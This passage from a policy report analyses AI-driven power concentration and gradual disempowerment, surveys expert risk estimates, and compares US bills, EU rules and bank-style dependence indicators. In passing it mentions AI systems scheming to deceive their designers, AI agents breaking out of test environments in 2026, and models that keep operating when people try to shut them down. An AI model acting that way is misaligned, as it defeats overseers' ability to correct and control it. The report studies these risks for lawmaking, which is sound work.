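Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that may end with nobody in charge. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the policy researchers Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs focus instead on a single actor or small group gaining control. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they describe power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist.

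Their definition of extreme power concentration has three parts. AI must enable an actor to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power. The actor must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. That disempowerment must also become structurally entrenched, reinforcing itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Someone can acquire power in an instant, for instance by hacking an AI system or seizing control of it by force. Power can also be acquired gradually, as when one country or laboratory builds a small lead that helps it build a larger one. Stead and Hobbs list several ways that power can then become entrenched. Leaders may no longer need the generals, officials or company directors who could once remove them, and ordinary people may no longer be able to bargain with their labour. Rivals may never catch up with a lead that sustains itself.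 The values built into AI systems may outlast the people who chose them, and a society may become unable to function without AI or to find an alternative.

This test is strict because it requires both entrenchment and severe disempowerment. A company that wins most of a market and loses it to a competitor five years later has acquired power without entrenching it. A military junta that falls within a month has disempowered people only briefly. A company with a permanent monopoly on translation software is entrenched, but probably has not severely disempowered most people.

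The definition is hard to use in law because it requires that nobody can reverse the situation. A regulator can rarely be sure that a hold on power is irreversible until attempts to reverse it have failed, and by then a finding of entrenchment would come too late. A law intended to prevent entrenchment would have to apply before regulators could be sure that the hold on power was irreversible.

### Three routes

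An institution can become dependent on AI through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose a state benefits agency starts using a model to draft its rulings. At first a caseworker checks every draft. The number of applications rises and the drafts are usually right, so managers tell caseworkers to check one in ten, and later one in a hundred. The agency stops replacing caseworkers who retire. After some years the director still has full legal authority, but nobody on the staff can do the work without the model or tell whether it is applying the rules correctly. The agency has also lost the people who might have refused an unlawful order or told a journalist about it.

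Competition explains the move away from human decisions less well in government than in business, because an agency that insists on human review will not go bankrupt. Tight budgets and long queues can also push an agency to automate, but a legislature can relieve them by paying for more staff. The agency could still return to human decisions while it had enough experienced people to train others. After they left, returning would interrupt payments that people live on, and few politicians would be willing to do that.

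Customers may come to depend on one provider simply because it has the best product. They build their procedures around it and let their older systems lapse, and their payments help the provider buy more computing power and stay ahead of its rivals. Once a hospital network or an army cannot leave, the provider can raise its prices, change its terms or threaten to withdraw if the government regulates it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A few companies therefore dominate supply, but these figures do not measure dependence, because customers may still be able to move between Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

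A provider can also use its position without taking over anything, for example by declining to supply a service. Mukunda writes in *Trillionaires and republics will be a toxic mix*, a 2026 opinion column, that in 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend coverage from Starlink, his company's satellite network, over Crimea, and so stalled a planned Ukrainian strike on the Russian fleet. Sharma and Monalisa see a similar risk in AI. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, they argue that governments remain sovereign in name while they increasingly rely on privately built systems to classify people, make predictions and sometimes use force.

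Checks and balances can weaken even if nobody abolishes them. Courts, legislatures and the press can restrain a government only if they find out what it is doing in time to object. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organization Forethought, told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that these checks had evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and that it was unclear whether they would carry over to AI.

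Suppose a president's office uses thousands of AI agents to draft orders, find legal arguments for them and screen officials for loyalty. Anyone affected can challenge an order in court, but the orders arrive faster than judges can hear the cases. Officials who object resign, and AI systems take over their work. Legislators receive long reports but don't have enough staff to check them. Constitutional lawyers already study a slower version of this process, usually called democratic backsliding. AI would speed it up and reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop an order.

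These processes can also reinforce one another. An agency that cannot work without a provider's model is in a poor position to investigate that provider. If the agency can no longer explain its own decisions, the legislature cannot properly oversee it either.

### Unplanned drift and deliberate accumulation

The benefits agency could drift into the same position without anyone planning it, as each manager solves that year's problem. A provider could also bring it about deliberately by offering the agency its model below cost, hiring the officials who understand the old system and lobbying against funding for a public alternative. All of this can be lawful. A governor could likewise prefer AI systems to caseworkers because the systems do not object to instructions.

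Unplanned drift does not necessarily put anyone in control. The essay *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes power concentration, in which a few actors hold most power, from a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear most is closer to a power shift, so it could fall outside Stead and Hobbs's definition, even though most people would have lost as much influence as they would under power concentration. Deliberate accumulation is more likely to produce a small group of winners. In a scenario from the interview with Hadshar, elections continue and whoever promises the nicest material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

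Outsiders would find it hard to tell drift from a deliberate plan to accumulate power. A ministry may sign a contract to save money, or because the supplier has spent years making itself indispensable, and the contract may look the same in both cases. A law that required proof of intent would miss drift and would catch deliberate accumulation only when someone had left evidence of a plan. But the two call for different remedies, because officials in a drifting institution may welcome a warning and change course, while someone accumulating power on purpose will try to stay just below any legal limit.

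### How likely do experts think it is?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

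Power centralization ranked fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, so the order among the four means very little. The experts gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changed (confidence interval 12 to 25 percent) and an 11 percent chance with mitigations. When the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

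The study's idea of a catastrophe was broader than SB 53's. It included authoritarian lock-in and a global collapse of democracy, as well as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert could therefore rate a slow loss of self-government as catastrophic even if nobody died.

The 18 percent figure needs some caution because the category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of inequality. Experts rated only their own fields, where they may be more worried than others would be, and people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than most experts. Of those who answered, 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The figure is also an average of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues list power centralization among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, because there are no historical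 rates to start from.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 forum post that links to Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The writer says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model that also takes gut estimates as inputs. These are one person's judgments, and their similarity to the Delphi figure does not confirm them, because the Delphi experts considered a different outcome over a much shorter period.

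Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. That reason would be weaker if the government already depended on the company. If the estimate is roughly right, the state laws regulate the less likely source of the danger, since they impose duties on developers and leave lawful federal activity out of their definition of harm.

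### Objections to the theory

Sceptics can argue that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk. If AI systems do not do what their owners want, the danger is misalignment, which researchers already study. If they do, the owners hold the power, and the danger is an ordinary concentration of power.

Kulveit and colleagues would argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Even if every system obeyed its owner and every owner had modest aims, competition could produce a result that none of them chose, just as many fishermen with reasonable catches can empty a sea. A sceptic could answer that this kind of problem is familiar and that human owners could still agree to stop. That is a fair criticism of any claim that the theory is wholly new, but it matters less for the law, because tests of a single model would not reveal harm caused by thousands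 of companies using obedient models, and a remedy aimed at one dominant company would not work if there were no such company.

Another objection is that power was concentrated long before AI. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, acknowledges that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men together were worth over $1 trillion. According to Mukunda, Musk alone was worth $1.11 trillion by June 2026, but John D. Rockefeller's fortune commanded a similar share of the American economy in 1913. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay about AI risk in general, argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that the necessary remedies are closer at hand. On this view, a legislature worried about power should look to tax, competition and campaign finance law before it writes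 a new AI statute.

Hadshar argues that power is still fairly widely distributed, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent, but that AI could change this. On Ball's argument, the old remedies might then fail. Rockefeller needed workers, and the government that regulated him needed taxpayers and officials. If AI removed those needs, fewer people would have the leverage to make anyone enforce the old laws. But that has not happened yet. Musk's influence over Starlink came from owning satellites, and governments can respond to that kind of power with existing laws.

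Concentrated power is not necessarily a catastrophe. Those who hold it may use it well, and under relative disempowerment most people could be richer than they are today. Stead and Hobbs accept part of this objection, because their definition requires severe disempowerment and entrenchment as well as concentration. For relative disempowerment, the best reply is that people who have lost their influence cannot protect what they have. If those in control later made a serious mistake or stopped being generous, nobody else could correct them. A theory about causes cannot settle whether the law should treat that loss as seriously as 50 deaths, because that is a question of values. A legislature could give the loss less weight and still want to know whether it was happening.

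## Which AI bills and proposals go beyond the single event?

At least one bill in the US Congress, S. 2938, would have the federal government study the gradual loss of rights and competition as well as sudden disasters. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. Most later proposals in Congress either keep California's single-incident threshold or focus on dangerous model abilities. The texts that move furthest from an event threshold come from the European Union and academic researchers.

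### Erosion as an "incident"

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme's first task would be to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines as incidents involving any of the following:

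- a loss of control over an AI system;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist organization will turn it into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators;
- an attempt to bring about any of these.

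The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and no dollar figure. The erosion item still fits awkwardly under the word "incident", because an incident happens on a particular date and erosion is the sum of many changes that may each seem minor. One could reconcile the two by looking for a single event within the erosion, such as a police force switching on a system for tracking protesters. The rest of the list supports this loose reading. A "risk" of weaponization and a "threat" to infrastructure can both exist before anything has happened, so the sponsors evidently did not use "incident" in its ordinary sense.

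The word "and" creates another problem because, read literally, the item requires erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets together. A model that destroyed competition in an industry but left civil liberties alone would not count. The item on infrastructure uses "safety or reliability", which suggests that the sponsors wrote "or" when they meant alternatives. But a later section calls for evaluations of whether models could threaten competition or undermine civil liberties, treating these as separate dangers. Courts also do not always take "and" literally. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that any one of three items joined by "and" was enough to deny a defendant relief from a mandatory minimum sentence. The ambiguity would matter less in S. 2938 than in a law with penalties for causing harm, since the definition only determines what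 the programme measures, and the department could choose to study each kind of erosion separately.

Changing "and" to "or" would not solve a bigger problem, which is that the programme would test one model at a time, estimating the likelihood of adverse incidents "for a given advanced AI system". Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and one serves 5 percent of a country's government agencies while the other serves 90 percent. The models would get the same results in a laboratory, although only the second company could coerce the government by threatening to cut off service. Tests can show whether a model is able to do a clerk's job or compile a file on a journalist, but not how many clerks have left, who ordered the file, or whether a customer could still switch to another supplier.

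The Energy Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to evaluate the potential of "tested AI systems" to threaten competition and undermine civil liberties. Under that wording, the Secretary could consider a little more evidence about markets but would still have to base the plan on the testing programme's findings.

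*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but omits erosion from the bill's targets, which it lists as loss of control, weaponization, infrastructure threats and scheming. The post is by a member of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. S. 2938 went to the Senate's commerce committee on introduction and will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

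### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was written almost a year later but returns to California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its casualty and property figures, the phrase "a single incident" and the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The bill makes only small changes to the definition, adding cyberweapons to the item on weapons and replacing the test of whether the model's help was expert-level with one of whether it was publicly available. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had put the same figures in a discussion draft in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

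The FRONTIER Act would lower the threshold for reporting but still require an incident. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if no harm resulted. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments might therefore have been reportable, if the agents' conduct amounted to a loss of control.

The bill's strongest power is limited to emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Gradual dependence could never justify such an order, and if hospitals and benefits agencies could not work without a model, a Secretary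 might hesitate to suspend it even when the danger was real.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let the government act before a catastrophe is imminent. That change would let officials intervene earlier but would not expand the kinds of harm they could act on.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the bill would leave in place general laws, rules for organizations that use AI, and states' rules on their own purchases. A state could still require its agencies to keep enough trained staff to work without a supplier's model, because that is a rule about the state's own use of AI.

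The bill also doesn't provide for revising what counts as a catastrophe. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could only raise them. As in California, officials would review only who is subject to the law.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach the floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy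 Roundup*, 2026).

Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the definition of catastrophic risk. The self-improvement rules would apply even if no incident had occurred, but they concern how companies build AI, not how much power anyone gains from it.

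### Rival plans and Anthropic's draft

Other members of Congress have proposed different tests. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a mid-November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several of them. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

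| Proposal | What its main powers or duties depend on | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Tests for "adverse AI incidents", including erosion | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | A single incident with California's figures | In House committees; Trahan revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A list of model abilities, such as continuing to operate when a person tries to shut it down | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |
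| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A model's capacity for recursive self-improvement | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | "Certain catastrophic incidents", which would let the government order a shutdown | Lieu plans to push for it |
| Cantwell's framework | Material safety and security incidents, including failures of critical safeguards | Policy framework |
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk above California's figures from one of three sources | Early private draft |

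The Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's plan would apply based on what a model can do, even if no incident has occurred, which makes them stricter than SB 53 for the most advanced systems. They might also delay gradual disempowerment, because a system that could replace people at nearly all cognitive work would probably have some of the listed abilities. But a benefits agency can replace its caseworkers with a model that has none of these abilities, as long as it drafts rulings well and cheaply.

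Anthropic's draft has a narrower trigger for government action than the FRONTIER Act. By Baker Botts' account, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's casualty or damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

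Baker Botts noted in early November that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would therefore have to rely on forecasts every time they used the power. This does not prove the threshold is too high, since the draft is meant to prevent such harm.

### A yearly assessment without an event

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires the largest of them to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation or use of their services, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

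*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out the four categories the company must consider: illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and harms connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. No minimum amount of harm applies, and effects on rights and elections can be "actual or foreseeable". A video platform must therefore consider whether its recommendation system could distort debate before an election, even if there has been no attack, leak or complaint.

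The advantage over SB 53 is that assessments follow a schedule, so a gradual change doesn't go unexamined just because it never causes a dramatic event. The drawback is that the Act is vague. It lists examples of systemic risk without defining the term, and Hacker and colleagues report that the recitals, which explain an EU law's provisions, give little guidance on elections because member states disagree about platforms' responsibility for political speech. They also summarize three criticisms from other scholars. Griffin argues that turning such broad terms into concrete measures involves value judgements and a struggle for power among regulators, companies and civil society. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario point out that different disciplines can model the same risk in incompatible ways, with no agreed method of choosing between them. Palumbo asks whether the law gives officials too much political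 discretion.

A US law that copied the civic discourse category would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to assess an agency's dependence on a supplier would be easier to defend, because it would not require a company to give its opinion on political speech.

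Article 34 also covers only part of the entrenchment problem. It deals with a service's effects on public debate, but not directly with the power a company gains when customers rely on it. An AI model falls under the Digital Services Act only when it is part of a covered platform or search engine. If a ministry became unable to write its own regulations without a model, the Act would not require anyone to assess that dependence.

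### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They draw on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose four criteria:

1. The harm is large in scale and scope, affecting much of a system.
2. It is collective, so that it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.
3. It may be irreversible.
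4. The system is complex enough for failures to spread in ways that people cannot fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. At the single-model level, hundreds of services rely on one model and share its faults. At the multi-model level, several models trained on similar data fail together, as when trading systems all sell at once. Model-platform risks arise when an AI system and a large platform amplify each other's effects. Model-institution risks arise when AI becomes part of government, policing or finance. Their example is predictive policing that turns past bias into decisions about where to send officers.

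The benefits agency that can no longer work without its model belongs at the model-institution level. A failure would disrupt payments to every claimant at once and weaken the legislature's oversight, and the agency could not easily rehire the caseworkers it had lost. "Potentially irreversible" is also a more practical test than Stead and Hobbs's requirement that nobody can contest or reverse the situation, because a regulator could apply it while there was still time to act.

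The AI Act would probably not cover the agency, because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of that requirement and reluctantly settle on one in which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly worse than older models do. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model drops out of the definition as newer ones overtake it, although its uses and risks are unchanged. Reliance on a model usually deepens as it ages and customers build around it, so the definition would tend to drop models as dependence on them grows.

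The EU regime is even narrower in practice. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole, but Hacker and colleagues question how much attention these will get.

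They propose several reforms:

- The AI Act should drop the restriction to the most advanced models. If legislators want to spare small companies, they should set separate limits on who has duties, based for example on computing power or company size.
- It should stop requiring an effect on the EU market, since harm to rights or democracy may have no clear market effect. Until then, official guidance should explain that market effects include effects on fundamental rights.
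- Companies that build AI into platforms should assess the model, the platform and the combination of the two, because a platform can turn a model's small error into a widespread one.
- Assessments under both laws should explicitly cover collective harms.

The first reform would remove the main obstacle to treating dependence as a systemic risk, but the criteria would still leave a lot to judgement. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, AI's false statements and its environmental effects, and conclude that all three can be systemic. Since every example qualifies, it is hard to tell what the criteria would exclude, and they include no numbers. The criteria would also change what a provider must assess without moving the duty to the institutions that use the model, so a developer in San Francisco would still have to judge whether a police force in Lyon had become unable to manage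 without it.

### When does market structure count?

A survey of twenty jurisdictions shows how rarely governments have tried to assess power in AI markets. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and South Korea. To sort these texts, they had to decide when the structure of a market amounts to a systemic risk. They had in mind the concentration of advanced AI in a few firms, dependence on a few suppliers of models or computing power, and lock-in. They set three conditions:

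1. The risk could impair all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy.
2. General-purpose AI drives the risk, as opposed to the structure of markets in general.
3. The text directs a named body to assess the risk or keep it under review. A regulator's standing commitment to do so itself also qualifies.

The conditions are a coding rule for researchers and have no legal force, but a legislature could borrow parts of them. They can be met without an incident or proof that harm has occurred. The third is especially useful because it concerns whether someone in particular has the job of looking.

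The first condition would work poorly in a law about entrenchment. Schwab and colleagues took their idea of severity partly from financial regulation, which focuses on breakdowns. A dominant supplier whose model worked perfectly might never impair the sector that relied on it, and the economy could grow while customers lost any ability to refuse the supplier's terms. On a strict reading, the condition would not be met until the supplier used its power in a way that disrupted the sector.

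Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing systemic risk from AI. Only two provisions involved monitoring the market instead of the models, and both came from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. In its 2024 review of foundation models, the authority committed to monitoring partnerships between companies to understand how the market was developing. Five provisions named concentration of power as a risk, compared with 21 for cyber risks, 15 for threats to democracy or manipulation of society, and 11 each for loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The categories overlap because one provision can name several risks.

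Few of the assessments would give the public or a regulator much useful information. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions required the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and only four jurisdictions had put any of these duties in binding law. Schwab and colleagues collected their material up to 30 July 2026 and left out defence and national security, where a government's dependence on an AI supplier may matter most. They did not choose the twenty jurisdictions to represent the rest of the world. The count is still striking because the researchers were looking for this kind of provision.

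Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act in which Gomez and others (2026) found no rule for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. A rule for adding up incidents would help with the 8,000 false invoices, and a rule for escalating irreversible harms would come closer to addressing entrenchment.

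### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

A legislature that assigned a body to monitor gradual entrenchment would also have to decide what that body should measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems in their theory. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They would also look for early signs of feedback between the three systems, for instance by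 tracking AI's role in lobbying.

Some of these measures would be easier to collect than others. A government could count the decisions that its agencies leave to AI, because it controls the records. To measure "AI share of GDP," statisticians would have to decide how much of a company's revenue comes from its software and how much from the staff who use it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand the law, but tax codes were long and obscure before AI, so a rise in complexity could have other causes.

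The larger difficulty is that the same measurement can describe different situations. If AI reads most of a hospital's scans, it may have freed doctors to spend time with patients, or the hospital may have lost the doctors who could check the readings. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence among the open research questions. Researchers also do not know the tipping points beyond which people could no longer recover their influence, so nobody could yet justify a particular figure as a legal limit.

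Some of their proposals would restrict AI directly, whatever the metrics showed. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit how independently AI systems act in certain fields, and restrict their ownership of assets or participation in markets. They could also tax AI revenue progressively, give some of the money to the public, and use some to subsidize human work in important sectors. A rule requiring a person to approve every refusal of a welfare benefit, for example, would apply from the first day, without proof of harm or dependence.

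Such rules would also be easy to follow without achieving their purpose. An official who has to approve 500 refusals a day will approve them without reading them, and the agency will still have complied. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of evasion because every limit gives up some of AI's potential value, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country that adopted such limits alone might also fall behind the others, leaving the strongest economies where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that might allow time to develop something better.

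Redistribution has a further drawback, which follows from their own theory. If automation left most citizens dependent on payments from a tax on AI, the tax would protect their incomes but also give the government more power over them.

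## Can indicators show dependence on one AI provider?

Nobody yet knows at what point a society could no longer recover the influence it had handed to AI. Bank regulators had a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had to decide which banks could damage the whole economy by failing. They set a numerical threshold and have applied it every year for more than a decade. European lawmakers later wrote related tests for technology companies. All of these tests can apply before anything has failed, but some come much closer than others to measuring dependence.

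### The score for important banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and bank regulators, scores large banks by how much damage their failure would do. *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the committee's international rules, sets out the method. The score does not depend on how likely a bank is to fail, so a careful bank that has never needed help can still score highly. The score works as an indicator-based trigger, a legal condition that takes effect when a measured quantity passes a set level.

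The Committee collects figures from the world's 75 largest banks and a few others. For each of 13 indicators, it divides a bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies the result by 10,000. A bank that handles 3 percent of the payments in the sample gets 300 points for payments. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the final score. The last column of the table lists what a regulator might measure for an AI provider and is not part of the bank rules.

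| Category | Bank indicators and their weights | Possible equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Customers' total spending on its models |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities (10% each) | Use of its models outside its home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) | Other companies' products that run on its models |
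| Substitutability | Client assets in safekeeping and payments (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) | Essential services with no tested alternative |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets and trading securities (6.67% each) | Time that customers would need for an orderly move |

Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply users could replace a provider, so it is the category closest to dependence.

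A bank's final score is the average of its five category scores, and the cut-off is 130 points. A bank with 1.3 percent of the sample total on every indicator would reach it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification as a global systemically important BHC* makes the same cut-off binding on US bank holding companies, which must calculate their scores every year. Regulators can use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off, but the Committee expects such cases to be rare and requires verifiable evidence.

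Banks above the cut-off must hold extra capital, so more of their funding has to come from shareholders, who absorb losses first. The 2026 list has 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). JPMorgan has the largest buffer, at 2.5 percent. BNP Paribas's buffer rose from 1.5 to 2 percent, and the rules did not require anyone to prove that something had gone wrong at the bank.

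An earlier edition of the Basel Committee's chapter gives the example of an imaginary bank that looks after 20 percent of the client assets in the sample. The bank scores 250 for size, 208.3 for interconnectedness, 391.6 for complexity, 62.5 for cross-border activity and 836.6 for substitutability. The Committee caps substitutability at 500, so the bank's average score is 282.5, which rounds to 283 and requires a buffer of 1.5 percent. Without the cap, the bank would score about 350 and move into the next band, which requires 2 percent.

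The Committee adopted the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability affected the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and safekeeping more than intended. *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that the cap kept JPMorgan out of the top band for the twelfth year in a row and that four other US banks also reached the limit. Once a bank is at the cap, becoming harder to replace no longer raises its score.

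An AI law that copied the whole method would have the same weakness. Suppose a company had a complete monopoly on everything in the substitutability category and scored zero in the other four. The cap would limit its substitutability score to 500, so its average across the five categories would be 100, below the cut-off of 130. A real monopolist would also score in other categories, and regulators could use their judgement to add it. Still, a law meant to address dependence would work better if substitutability had its own threshold instead of being averaged with size and complexity.

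Because the score uses shares, it also misses growth across a whole sector. If five equally large AI companies each served a fifth of a country's agencies, their shares would stay the same whether the agencies used AI for 1 percent of their decisions or 90 percent. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting the decisions made mainly by AI, which would capture that change. A bank-style score can identify the providers that matter most, but it needs to be used with a measure of how much work people still do.

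### Critical technology suppliers to finance

Regulators have already extended this way of thinking to the companies that supply banks with technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisors designate suppliers as critical, which places them under direct oversight.

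*The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes how the supervisors chose these providers. The supervisors collected the registers and assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They then notified the providers they considered critical and heard their objections before making a final decision.

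The European Supervisory Authorities published a list of 19 critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. *DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the list includes cloud, data centre and network providers as well as suppliers of specialised financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names companies including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

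The list has had one clear success in identifying suppliers whose failure would spread. According to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European firms for hours in October 2026, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. The supervisors had designated both companies a year earlier, although designation did not prevent the outages. Such failures are common enough to count, since DORA's first annual report attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). But failure statistics are of little use for detecting dependence on a supplier that never fails and that its customers cannot leave, so the contract registers are more useful for this purpose.

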